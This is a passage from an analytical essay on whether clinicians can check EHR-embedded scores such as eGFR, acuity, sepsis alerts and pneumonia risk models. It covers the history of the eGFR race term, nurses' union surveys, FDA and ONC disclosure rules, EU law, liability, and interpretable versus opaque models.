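The race term dates from 1999. Researchers had data from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial of diet and blood pressure treatment in which patients had both a creatinine test and a direct measurement of filtration. The 197 Black patients, out of 1,628 in total, had higher creatinine than the white patients. The researchers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass and added a multiplier for race.

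They cited three studies for that explanation. According to Franks, in *Why should we eliminate the Black race coefficient from eGFR equations?*, the three included only 176 Black children and adults in total and had little to do with muscle mass. The title of one describes racial variation in creatine kinase, an enzyme distinct from creatinine, as "unrelated to lean body mass". The developers of the 2009 formula had a larger and more diverse group of patients but cited no further evidence about muscle.

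Doctors did not have to look up the formula or even ask for the result. Cleveland Clinic Laboratories' *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Updates* shows that the estimate came with every blood panel that included creatinine. Franks describes clinicians choosing between a Black and a non-Black value, sometimes based on how a patient looked. The formula had no option for someone with one Black parent.

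The adjustment was therefore visible. The weak evidence behind it was also public, but a doctor would have had to read the 1999 paper and follow its references to find it. Some medical students and faculty members pressed their institutions to justify the term, and some hospitals dropped it on their own. In July 2020, after calls across the country to reconsider race in clinical formulas, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. It compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function and published its recommendations in September 2021.

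One option, described in AACC's *How Well Does the CKD-EPI 2021 eGFR Equation Compare*, was to give everyone the non-Black value. The task force instead recommended a formula with new weights, which its developers had fitted without race. Titus reports that they used data from 8,254 people for the creatinine version and tested their new formulas on 4,050 others. For the same group of men, it is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

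The 55-year-old now has an eGFR of 19, whatever his race. This falls between the two old values because one formula has to fit everybody. The estimate tends to be slightly low for Black patients and slightly high for others. In *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, the US government's kidney institute (NIDDK) acknowledges a small bias and considers it acceptable.

The old term captured a real average difference in the data, and Franks notes that this difference has persisted in newer research that accounted for body size. The term improved the formula's performance in one check, but its rationale was poor and it required an input that doctors could not define. Removing it meant deciding that a little accuracy was worth giving up. Doctors could not have made that decision while they believed the muscle explanation was settled.

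Miller, a laboratory specialist who helped write the guidance on the switch, told the laboratory magazine CLN that it was "surprisingly easy" because only the coefficients changed. Cleveland Clinic Laboratories switched from the MDRD formula on 26 February 2022. The National Kidney Foundation wrote a notice that laboratories could adapt for their doctors. Without one, a doctor could have mistaken a drop in a Black patient's eGFR from 21 to 19 for a sign that the patient's kidneys were getting worse.

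### Nurses' accounts of computed acuity and hand-offs

Acuity measures how ill a patient is and how much nursing they need, and hospitals use it to decide how many nurses to put on a shift. Nurses at Kennedy's hospital used to assess it with a questionnaire that classed each patient as low, medium or high need. The questions covered, for example, how many medicines the patient took and whether any were given intravenously.

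Kennedy told Cockerell that in 2018 the hospital replaced the questionnaire with an Epic program that calculated a score from the chart, and announced the change to staff by email. A patient might score 240, but nurses did not know where the number came from or what counted as high. The questionnaire had given them a reason that a manager could follow, but they could not use the new score to argue that a patient needed a nurse to herself.

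Kennedy belongs to National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, which has collected most of the available accounts. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in its members' workplaces.

National Nurses United surveyed its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half said their employer used software to calculate acuity, and 69% of those said the result did not match their own assessment. About 12% had computer-generated hand-offs, and 48% of that group reported mismatches. Where hospitals used scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement.

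The union published these figures in a press release calling for an immediate pause on AI in health care. It gave no response rate, and nurses with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The hand-off figure comes from only about 280 nurses. A mismatch doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right, or how often they disagreed, since a nurse who disagreed once a month could give the same answer as one who disagreed every day.

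The individual accounts are more useful because they describe faults that a hospital could check. In *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, nurses at the Kaiser Permanente hospitals say that Epic's system gives too little weight to some treatments that need constant attention, such as continuous bladder irrigation. One nurse says that it counts patient education only during discharge, although she teaches patients throughout their stay. The software also relies on what nurses have already charted, and they chart late on busy shifts, so it may underestimate the workload on the ward that most needs extra staff.

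At Keck Medicine in Los Angeles, nurses objected when the hospital announced a system called Clairvia. Their old system gave clear examples of each level of patient acuity and let nurses add reasons for choosing a higher one. After the nurses demanded to bargain and prepared to picket, management confirmed in a memo that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on how many nursing hours a patient needs.

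Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse with 29 years' experience, told Hwang that his hospital had replaced the hand-off conversation between shifts with a summary assembled by the EHR. One summary left out a drug that a colleague had recorded in an unexpected part of the chart, and Breslin could have given a harmful dose. He found the entry because he knew which drugs the patient's condition normally required and looked for them. A new nurse might not have known that anything was missing.

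Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’* reports that one health system declined to comment on the nurses' claims and that Oracle Health, which sells Clairvia, did not respond. Some nurses praise these tools. In an article published by the University of California, one credits an AI model with identifying emergency patients who don't need the full sepsis protocol. Because an employer published that account, it deserves the same caution as the union's.

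Later evidence from outside the union points the same way but is also thin. Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, 59% used staffing and acuity algorithms, 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when context was missing, and only 38% felt safe overriding it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), which drew on focus groups, found that nurses often had no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

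### What an outage can test

When an EHR goes down, staff lose its scores, filled-in fields and drafts all at once, so an outage seems like a natural test of whether they can work without these features. In May 2024, a ransomware attack cut off access to electronic records at Ascension, which ran about 140 American hospitals, and the company didn't fully restore access until mid-June. Staff went back to paper, and some told reporters about medication errors and late or lost laboratory results.

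These problems don't show that staff had forgotten how to assess a patient, because they had also lost access to medication lists, allergies, past results and electronic orders, which clinical judgement can't replace. A fair test would take away only the score. Mass General Brigham and Tufts already hid sepsis scores from staff to measure the software's accuracy. A hospital could do the same on some wards and compare how quickly nurses called for help there and on wards that still showed the score.

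During an outage, staff can replace only some features by hand. A nurse can add up NEWS2 on a printed chart, and a doctor with a creatinine result can work out the eGFR on a calculator. Nobody can reproduce a boosted-tree sepsis score this way, so staff would have to use NEWS2 or their own judgement instead, which works only if they have kept in practice.

### The argument from older scores

Some experts defend opaque algorithms by arguing that clinicians have never known how most of their tools were derived, as Cerrato and Halamka describe in *We Need to Open Up the AI Black Box*. Doctors use CHA2DS2-VASc to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, adding points for age, diabetes, high blood pressure and a few other factors, but few of them know the research behind the points. Many also use FRAX, which estimates ten-year fracture risk, without having looked at its mathematics.

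There are good reasons to accept the argument. Medicine depends on dividing up expert work, and a doctor who insisted on deriving every drug dose and laboratory method would treat very few patients. Statisticians are also better than cardiologists at estimating statistical weights. Some skills, such as tasting urine to detect diabetes, aren't worth keeping. The reasoning that software replaces wasn't always clear or sound, either. Somebody had to choose the questions on Kennedy's acuity form, and experienced nurses often can't explain their intuition.

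Cerrato and Halamka reply that respected organisations support the older scores. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology recommend CHA2DS2-VASc, and the National Osteoporosis Foundation supports FRAX. When Cerrato and Halamka wrote, no major professional association had recommended a specific AI algorithm in this way. A doctor can reasonably use a score without knowing its derivation if someone competent has examined the derivation and she can find out what they concluded.

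The argument therefore holds for only some features, depending on who still has the reasoning and whether a clinician can get it from them.

| Feature | Who has the reasoning | Can a clinician reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| CHA2DS2-VASc | Published research and guideline committees | Yes, in a library or online |
| eGFR | Published research and kidney specialists | Yes |
| Acuity score at Kennedy's hospital | Presumably Epic | Not by the nurses, in his account |
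| Automated hand-off | The nurse who has just gone off shift | Yes, if someone phones her |
| Boosted-tree sepsis score | The vendor, for the design but not fully for one patient's score | Partly, through the hospital |

The division of labour between those who review a score and those who use it has worked well for CHA2DS2-VASc. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology recommended a version without the point for female sex, so doctors who had never read the original research still benefited when others reconsidered it.

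The kidney formula also meets the test, yet its race term lasted until 2021. Specialists had the 1999 paper, and any doctor could have asked them about it. GPs could have compared their QRISK2 scores with a public website, but the error went unnoticed for years. Each user could assume that somebody else had checked. Once the two kidney organisations made a task force responsible for reviewing the race term, the review took 14 months.

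The company that sells an acuity score employs the people best placed to do that job. The Keck memo instead leaves the final decision to a nurse, but this protects patients only while nurses there can still judge acuity without Clairvia.

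## What must be disclosed to clinicians by law?

American law gives clinicians no general right to see how a score works. The closest it comes is in medical device law, where decision-support software can avoid regulation as a device if the professional using it can check the basis of its recommendations. Federal certification rules went further from January 2025, but the government has repealed the relevant parts, effective 28 December 2026. In the EU, the main duties won't apply before December 2027. None of these rules requires a vendor to disclose its formula to clinicians.

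### When a clinician's check replaces the regulator's

Companies generally need the FDA's clearance or approval before they sell software that counts as a medical device, unless the risk is low. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of this system. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the four criteria that such software must meet:

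1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options to her.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" of the recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

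Under the fourth criterion, the FDA doesn't review a product before sale if clinicians can judge its recommendations for themselves. Otherwise, the product is a device and the vendor has to satisfy the FDA.

The guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The earlier version moved the exclusion of urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth but, as National Law Review pointed out, kept some of the old wording. The later version made a minor correction on this point. Neither version is binding, and vendors may meet the criteria in other ways.

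The FDA recommends that a vendor meet the fourth criterion by stating the product's purpose and its intended users and patients. The vendor should also list the inputs, explain why they matter and how staff should obtain them, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The description should let a clinician tell whether the data came from patients like hers and how well the product did in validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant details and point out missing or unexpected values.

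A clinician could use this information to check the inputs, part of the rationale and the published performance, but could not redo the calculation, because the vendor has to summarise only its general approach. The FDA's examples of an approach include "statistical modeling" and "AI/ML techniques", so a boosted-tree model could meet this requirement.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much disclosure it considers enough. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes if it identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them and flags missing data. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and published a summary of its performance. The clinician can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate,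 or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

A vendor could meet part of the legal test by listing those variables as contributing factors. In experiments so far, this kind of display has done little to help clinicians notice wrong outputs. The FDA suggests that some developers test whether users understand the display, which is easier to show than whether users catch errors with it.

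### A sepsis alert and a heart-risk score

The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Lyell and colleagues found no significant effect on automation bias when they interrupted students who were prescribing, but they did not simulate an emergency. The FDA's point about time is convincing whether or not urgency worsens automation bias.

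The FDA has not defined "time-critical", an omission noted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Its examples give some idea of the boundary:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke, based on the patient's record | Device |
| Alert for deterioration, based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device |
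| Risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Prediction of hospital admission for heart failure, based on daily readings | Device |
| Risk of a future heart attack or similar event, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement if it meets the other criteria |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | No enforcement if it meets the other criteria |

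An alert from Epic's sepsis model closely matches the first row. The FDA's reasoning doesn't depend on how simple the model is. An EHR that added up NEWS2 and alerted staff to a total of 7 would probably also count as a device, even though a nurse can check the sum in under a minute. A long-term heart-risk score made of thousands of decision trees might not count as one, because the doctor has time to read about it.

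Under the third criterion, the FDA expects software to offer options, and it regards a single specific output as a sign that the software is directing the clinician. However, it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The heart-risk score benefits from this change because the FDA's examples include long-term risk scores. Another example is software that recommends one particular antibiotic.

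Such a product may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change its policy. In practice, the vendor will decide while designing the software that only one antibiotic is appropriate. A doctor who sees one drug instead of five has less reason to think about alternatives.

The leniency doesn't remove the need for independent review, so the vendor of a heart-risk score should still describe its inputs, data and validation. These documents describe the model as its developers designed it. Even with perfect documentation of the formula, TPP's version of QRISK2 would still have produced wrong scores because diagnosis codes were missing.

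The FDA doesn't appear to have taken public action against any EHR vendor over a built-in score. This kind of product can get clearance, as AgileMD's eCART did in 2024. But the vendor first decides whether its own software is a device, and nobody outside the company has to confirm that decision before sale. The agency may have raised concerns with vendors privately, but from the outside, its written position on sepsis alerts looks much stricter than its enforcement.

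The guidance barely covers AI-written text. The FDA lists patient summaries and discharge papers among the functions that can fall outside device regulation, provided the clinician can review their basis. Links to the source notes would help a vendor argue that the clinician can do this, although the links don't show what the text leaves out.

### The 31 items that vendors had to provide

ONC could require disclosure another way, through its certification of EHRs. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals and doctors must use a certified EHR to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so few vendors can do without certification.

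ONC (2024) added the disclosure duties in HTI-1, its first "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability" rule. The duties covered predictive tools, meaning those whose algorithms had learned relationships from training data. The definition applied regardless of how risky the tool was, as DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) points out. It included plain regression as well as neural networks. Large language models would probably also count if an EHR vendor supplied them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

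From January 2025, vendors had to make 31 items of information about each predictive tool available to users. ONC called these items source attributes, and most people called the result a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the attributes: who built and paid for the tool, what it was for and for which patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in validation, and how the vendor would maintain and monitor it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), vendors could show the card on screen, put it behind a click or link to it elsewhere, as long as it was in plain language.

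Cards like these could have exposed some problems in earlier products. If the score that Obermeyer and colleagues tested had been part of a certified EHR, its vendor would have had to state that its output was a predicted cost.

According to HIMSS, ONC's earlier certification rules already required disclosure of the funding source for decision support. Those rules were in force while Practice Fusion's alert was running. Requiring vendors to name the funder works only if they are honest or somebody checks.

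The cards also did not have to include the formula or the weights. They described the tool in general, so they could not show that the breathing rate it used for a particular patient was six hours old. For some items, including external validation, a vendor could comply by stating that it had no information. EHR vendors had to fill in cards only for tools they supplied themselves, not for the many that hospitals get from other companies.

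HTI-1 separately required vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools, which a hospital could not do by reading a card. Vendors had to analyse problems such as unreliable or unfair predictions, take steps to reduce them, and publish a summary of what they did.

### Why ONC removed them

ONC proposed dropping the cards on 29 December 2025, less than a year after vendors had to start providing them. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. It removes every source attribute and the risk-management duties, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

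The change undoes HTI-1 and also removes the attributes for rules based on published evidence, such as a reminder that follows a screening guideline. Some of these attributes, including the funding source, came from the older certification rules. The old criterion that contained them expired in January 2025, and National Law Review reports that ONC declined to reinstate it. An EHR vendor can therefore sell a certified system without telling doctors who funded an alert.

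ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, presents the changes as a way to relieve developers of unnecessary work and give them more time for what their customers need. On the cards in particular, National Law Review reports that ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also reasoned that the cost of compliance discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. ONC's proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

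The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show what the cards cost. ONC assumes developers will invest the savings in new technology instead of lowering their prices.

The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the cards and asked ONC to leave the decision-support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they could reveal whether a system was likely to produce biased or incorrect conclusions. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal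 opposed it.

ONC had proposed removing 34 of 60 criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final version as significantly scaled back. The final version still removes the cards. EHR Association (2026), a trade group for vendors, welcomed several of the final changes but did not mention the cards in its statement.

### What low use shows

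If few clinicians opened the cards, that may be because they found them useless. A card is the same for every patient, so a doctor would learn little from it about whether to believe one patient's score of 14. She needs to know whether that patient's blood count is missing and how old his vital signs are. For that purpose, ONC's conclusion seems right.

Poor presentation could produce the same result. The rule let vendors put the card behind a link, and a busy nurse has little reason to follow a link to 31 items of technical information. ONC could have asked vendors to test a shorter version on the main screen, with only the target, the share of alerts that are correct and the patients for whom the tool works badly. The test would have shown whether clinicians ignored the card because of its content or its format.

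The count may also have missed the people who needed the cards most. Commenters told ONC that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee these tools. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and five analysts who review new software. If only the analysts study the card before the hospital switches on a sepsis model, about 0.25% of the potential readers have used it, but their decision could still affect every patient on the wards.

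ONC described the cards differently in 2024, when its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* urged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" But the idea that organisations would use the cards also predates the 2026 criticism. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, an association for health information professionals, explains that the attributes would help organisations judge whether predictive tools were fair, valid and safe.

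The evidence on the cards' use also came from developers, who had to pay for the cards and stood to gain from their removal, though they may well have reported it accurately. A hospital may read a card closely only when it buys or replaces a tool. Less than a year passed between the start of the duty and the proposal to end it, and many hospitals had bought their sepsis model long before the duty began.

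Low use by clinicians is therefore a good argument against treating the cards as a bedside safeguard, but it does little to show that they shouldn't be required. To judge the requirement, ONC would have needed to know whether hospitals with good cards rejected more bad tools, or set better thresholds, than hospitals without them.

### What still applies in the United States

A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals make the 31 items a condition of purchase and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large academic system has the lawyers and purchasing power to insist on this, while a small rural hospital has less of both.

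Commenters on HTI-5 warned that functions no longer required for certification could return as paid extras. ONC replied that customers probably already pay for them and might now be able to see the price separately. Separate prices could help buyers compare optional features, but ONC's reply is less reassuring about information they need to decide whether a product is safe.

Device law also gives vendors some reason to keep describing their products. The information the FDA recommends under its fourth criterion overlaps heavily with the source attributes, so a vendor that stopped providing this information could find it harder to argue that its heart-risk score is not a device. That reason is weak while enforcement seems unlikely.

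The anti-discrimination rule that ONC mentions is based on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies it to any tool that a hospital or practice uses to support clinical decisions, including a paper chart. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination.

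The hospital has this duty even if it bought the tool and can't inspect how it works. HTI-1 required vendors to state whether a tool used such demographic data, and in 2024 ONC advised clinicians that the source attributes could help them comply with the anti-discrimination rule. HTI-5 removes the requirement for vendors but leaves the hospital's duty in place. When HHS judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it can consider what information the hospital had from the developer, so a small hospital that asked and got no answer may have a defence, though that would not make its patients any safer.

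A hospital that looked for sensitive inputs would quickly find the old race term in the kidney formula. It would miss the cost score, which did not use race, though the regulation's general ban on discrimination still covers that kind of tool. The regulation does not require the hospital to tell its doctors what it finds.

State laws that affect EHR features mostly cover what patients must be told. In California, a practice that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A statement in the message can't prove that this review took place. Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations, and to review the records the AI creates. A doctor can comply with both laws without knowing how the software works.

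### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These usually include risk scores that inform diagnosis or treatment, because European device law generally treats such scores as medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk whether or not the system is a medical device, including triage of emergency patients. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not be high-risk on either basis.

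Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisation using them, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe the required input data and the system's performance for particular patient groups, and include information that helps explain the output. The provider must give these instructions to the hospital, and doctors depend on the hospital to pass them on.

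The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would not meet that standard by assigning a triage nurse who is allowed to override a score but has never learned what it measures.

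The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. A patient who believes a decision harmed her health could ask the hospital what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers the listed uses, such as emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient could therefore ask about a triage score in the emergency department but perhaps not about a sepsis score on the ward.

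| Check | FDA's fourth criterion | HTI-1, until December 2026 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Lists the inputs and flags missing values for the patient | Lists the inputs in general | Specifies the input data where appropriate |
| Calculation | General method only | Not included | No formula, but enough to interpret the output |
| Rationale | Purpose, data and main variables | Purpose, data and cautions | Purpose, limits and, where applicable, help in explaining the output |
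| Performance | Results of validation studies | Measures of validity and fairness, where available | Accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, results by group |

None of the EU duties in the table applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions and evidence of performance.

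### Who is liable when nobody could check the score?

American courts have decided few cases about predictive scores, so the starting point is ordinary negligence law. Courts ask what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. Following or overriding a score does not by itself determine whether the doctor was negligent.

Suppose the patient in the hypothetical emergency department sued. Her lawyer would argue that a careful doctor would have seen her sooner, whatever the screen showed. The doctor could reply that the hospital had told staff to prioritize patients by the ratings, and that nobody had told her how heavily the software weighted a normal pulse. This might shift some blame to the hospital, but it would probably not excuse the doctor if the patient's confusion alone called for an urgent review.

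Overriding a high score creates a different problem, because the EHR records the alert. Suppose a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient turns out to have sepsis. Most such alerts are false, so a careful doctor will dismiss many of them, but a jury sees only the one that was right. The doctor needs the alert's positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) to explain her decision, and she may be unable to get it if neither the vendor nor the hospital has disclosed it.

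These risks may push doctors to follow the software even when they doubt it. Examining the patient and writing down the reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the score is both legally safer and medically better. Few doctors will manage that every time on a busy ward with dozens of alerts.

Hospitals are liable for the negligence of their employees and, in many states, for their own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment. A hospital that switched on a sepsis model without testing it, or left a known fault in place, would be at greater legal risk than one with a record of its checks. Without model cards, a hospital may also find it harder to show that it chose the product carefully.

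Suing the vendor is harder. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product under product liability law, and vendors' contracts may shift responsibility to the customer. A vendor can also argue that it only supplied information and that the doctor made the decision. The FDA's fourth criterion gives this argument some support, because software outside device regulation is supposed to let the doctor judge for herself. But if she could not review the basis of the score, the patient's lawyer can argue that the software was a device and that the vendor sold it without the FDA review it needed.

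The patient usually has to prove that the score was defective and that it caused the harm. Her lawyer can ask the court to order the vendor to hand over the model, but will then need an expert to interpret it. If nobody can work through the score by hand, obtaining and interpreting the model could cost more than the claim is worth.

An EU directive on product liability eases the patient's burden of proof. It treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is probably right. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the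 presumption. The directive doesn't cover claims against the doctor, which still depend on each country's negligence law.

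## What would make these features checkable?

Software could restore the first of the four checks with little effort by showing clinicians every input and when it was recorded. The other checks would take more work, and people disagree about which are worth it. Some want developers to build models that a person can read, while others would accept a model that nobody can read, provided someone has shown that it works.

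### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She calls a model interpretable if its developers have restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it agrees with what experts know. For example, they might allow only a few terms or make the predicted risk always rise with a certain measurement.

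Rudin's main claim is that such restrictions often reduce accuracy very little when the data are structured, like the ages and test results in a health record. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions significantly by reading its models to find faults in the data and then correcting those faults.

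A readable model also lets a professional allow for facts the software doesn't have. Rudin describes COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects many judges don't know this. In the invented emergency case, a short points table would have shown the doctor how much the normal pulse counted, so she could have discounted it because of the beta-blocker.

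Long calculations also give staff more chances to make errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 answers, so if staff get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of completed forms would contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS did.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is harder to defend for some medical scores. Waxler and colleagues' boosted trees consistently beat a regression that used the same information, and eCART clearly beat NEWS at Yale. Rudin could answer that nobody has tried hard enough to build a better readable score. That may be true for eCART, since NEWS uses far fewer inputs. But she could say that however large the gap was, so it doesn't settle whether she is right.

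Rudin proposes two rules that would produce better evidence. The stricter one would bar vendors from selling an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performed equally well. The milder one would require them to report how accurate a readable model was at the same task. The milder rule seems better, because a poor definition of "readable" would do less harm under it. That rule would also have shown hospitals how much of eCART's lead came from its trees and how much from its extra inputs.

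### The case for tested models

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They have also harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because, in theory, this would stop the cancer from returning, and they continued until trials proved the theory wrong.

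Defenders of opaque models argue that accuracy matters more than explanations. They say that a doctor's own judgement is often hard for others to inspect, and that a readable score does harm if it misses more sick patients. They want developers to test each model for one specific use, and hospitals to use it only for that purpose.

The comparison with drugs is the weak point. A company must normally run trials before it can sell a new drug, but hospitals had been using Epic's first sepsis score for about three years before the Michigan test appeared. A tablet also contains the same dose everywhere, while the score's accuracy varied widely between hospitals, so a good result at one was weak evidence that it would work at another. Even an accurate score helps patients only if clinicians respond to it well. They might do better with a slightly less accurate score that they understand, though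 that would need testing too.

### What the pneumonia model had learned

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case that tests both positions. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

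The rule described the data correctly. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, by removing asthma from the inputs, say, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and therefore looked safe. They chose logistic regression instead because they could simply change the weight on asthma.

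Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built a more accurate readable model from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients:

log-odds of death = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one input adds to the risk at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid for two inputs that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The model had 46 curves and 10 grids, few enough for a doctor to look through. The table gives the AUROC for this task and a second one, measured on patients held back from training.

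| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and grids | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On these two tasks, Rudin's claim holds, because the readable model did as well as the opaque ones or better. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time anyone who looked at the curve could see it and set it to zero. Another curve showed a problem with the inputs, because no patient had a recorded pulse between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently coded every normal pulse as 0.

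An ordinary performance test would not have caught the asthma error. Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma and pneumonia all go to intensive care and 50 of them die, but 200 would have died at home. A model that gives each patient a 5% risk matches the recorded deaths exactly. Testers would get the same result if they looked at asthma patients separately, or at another hospital that treated them the same way. Correcting the model would make it look less accurate. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have revealed the error, but only by putting those patients in danger.

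People who favour testing can reply that the model was never wrong. It predicted death under the usual treatment, and the mistake was using it to answer a different question. Caruana (2022) partly agrees, describing the model in slides for a talk as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone used it to make treatment decisions. A clear statement of what the model predicted might have warned the researchers of a problem without anyone reading the model. But it would not have shown them that the problem was asthma, which they learned from the readable rule.

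Reading the model also has limits. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma, and the 1990s researchers hadn't recognised either problem. The right weight for asthma couldn't be determined from the data, because so few patients with asthma had gone without intensive treatment. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues presented only the six largest for each of three patients. With a model that large, a clinician is again reading a list of top factors, although this list comes directly from the model.

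### Which measures restore which checks

Hospitals don't have to wait for this argument to end, because several practical measures work with either kind of model.

| Measure | Inputs | Calculation | Rationale | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs shown with times | Yes | No | A little | No |
| Readable model | Can expose odd data | Yes, if short | Yes, for a reader who knows the medicine | No |
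| One-page label | No | No | Target and proper use | Reported figures only |
| Silent local trial | Finds widespread faults | No | No | Yes, at that hospital |
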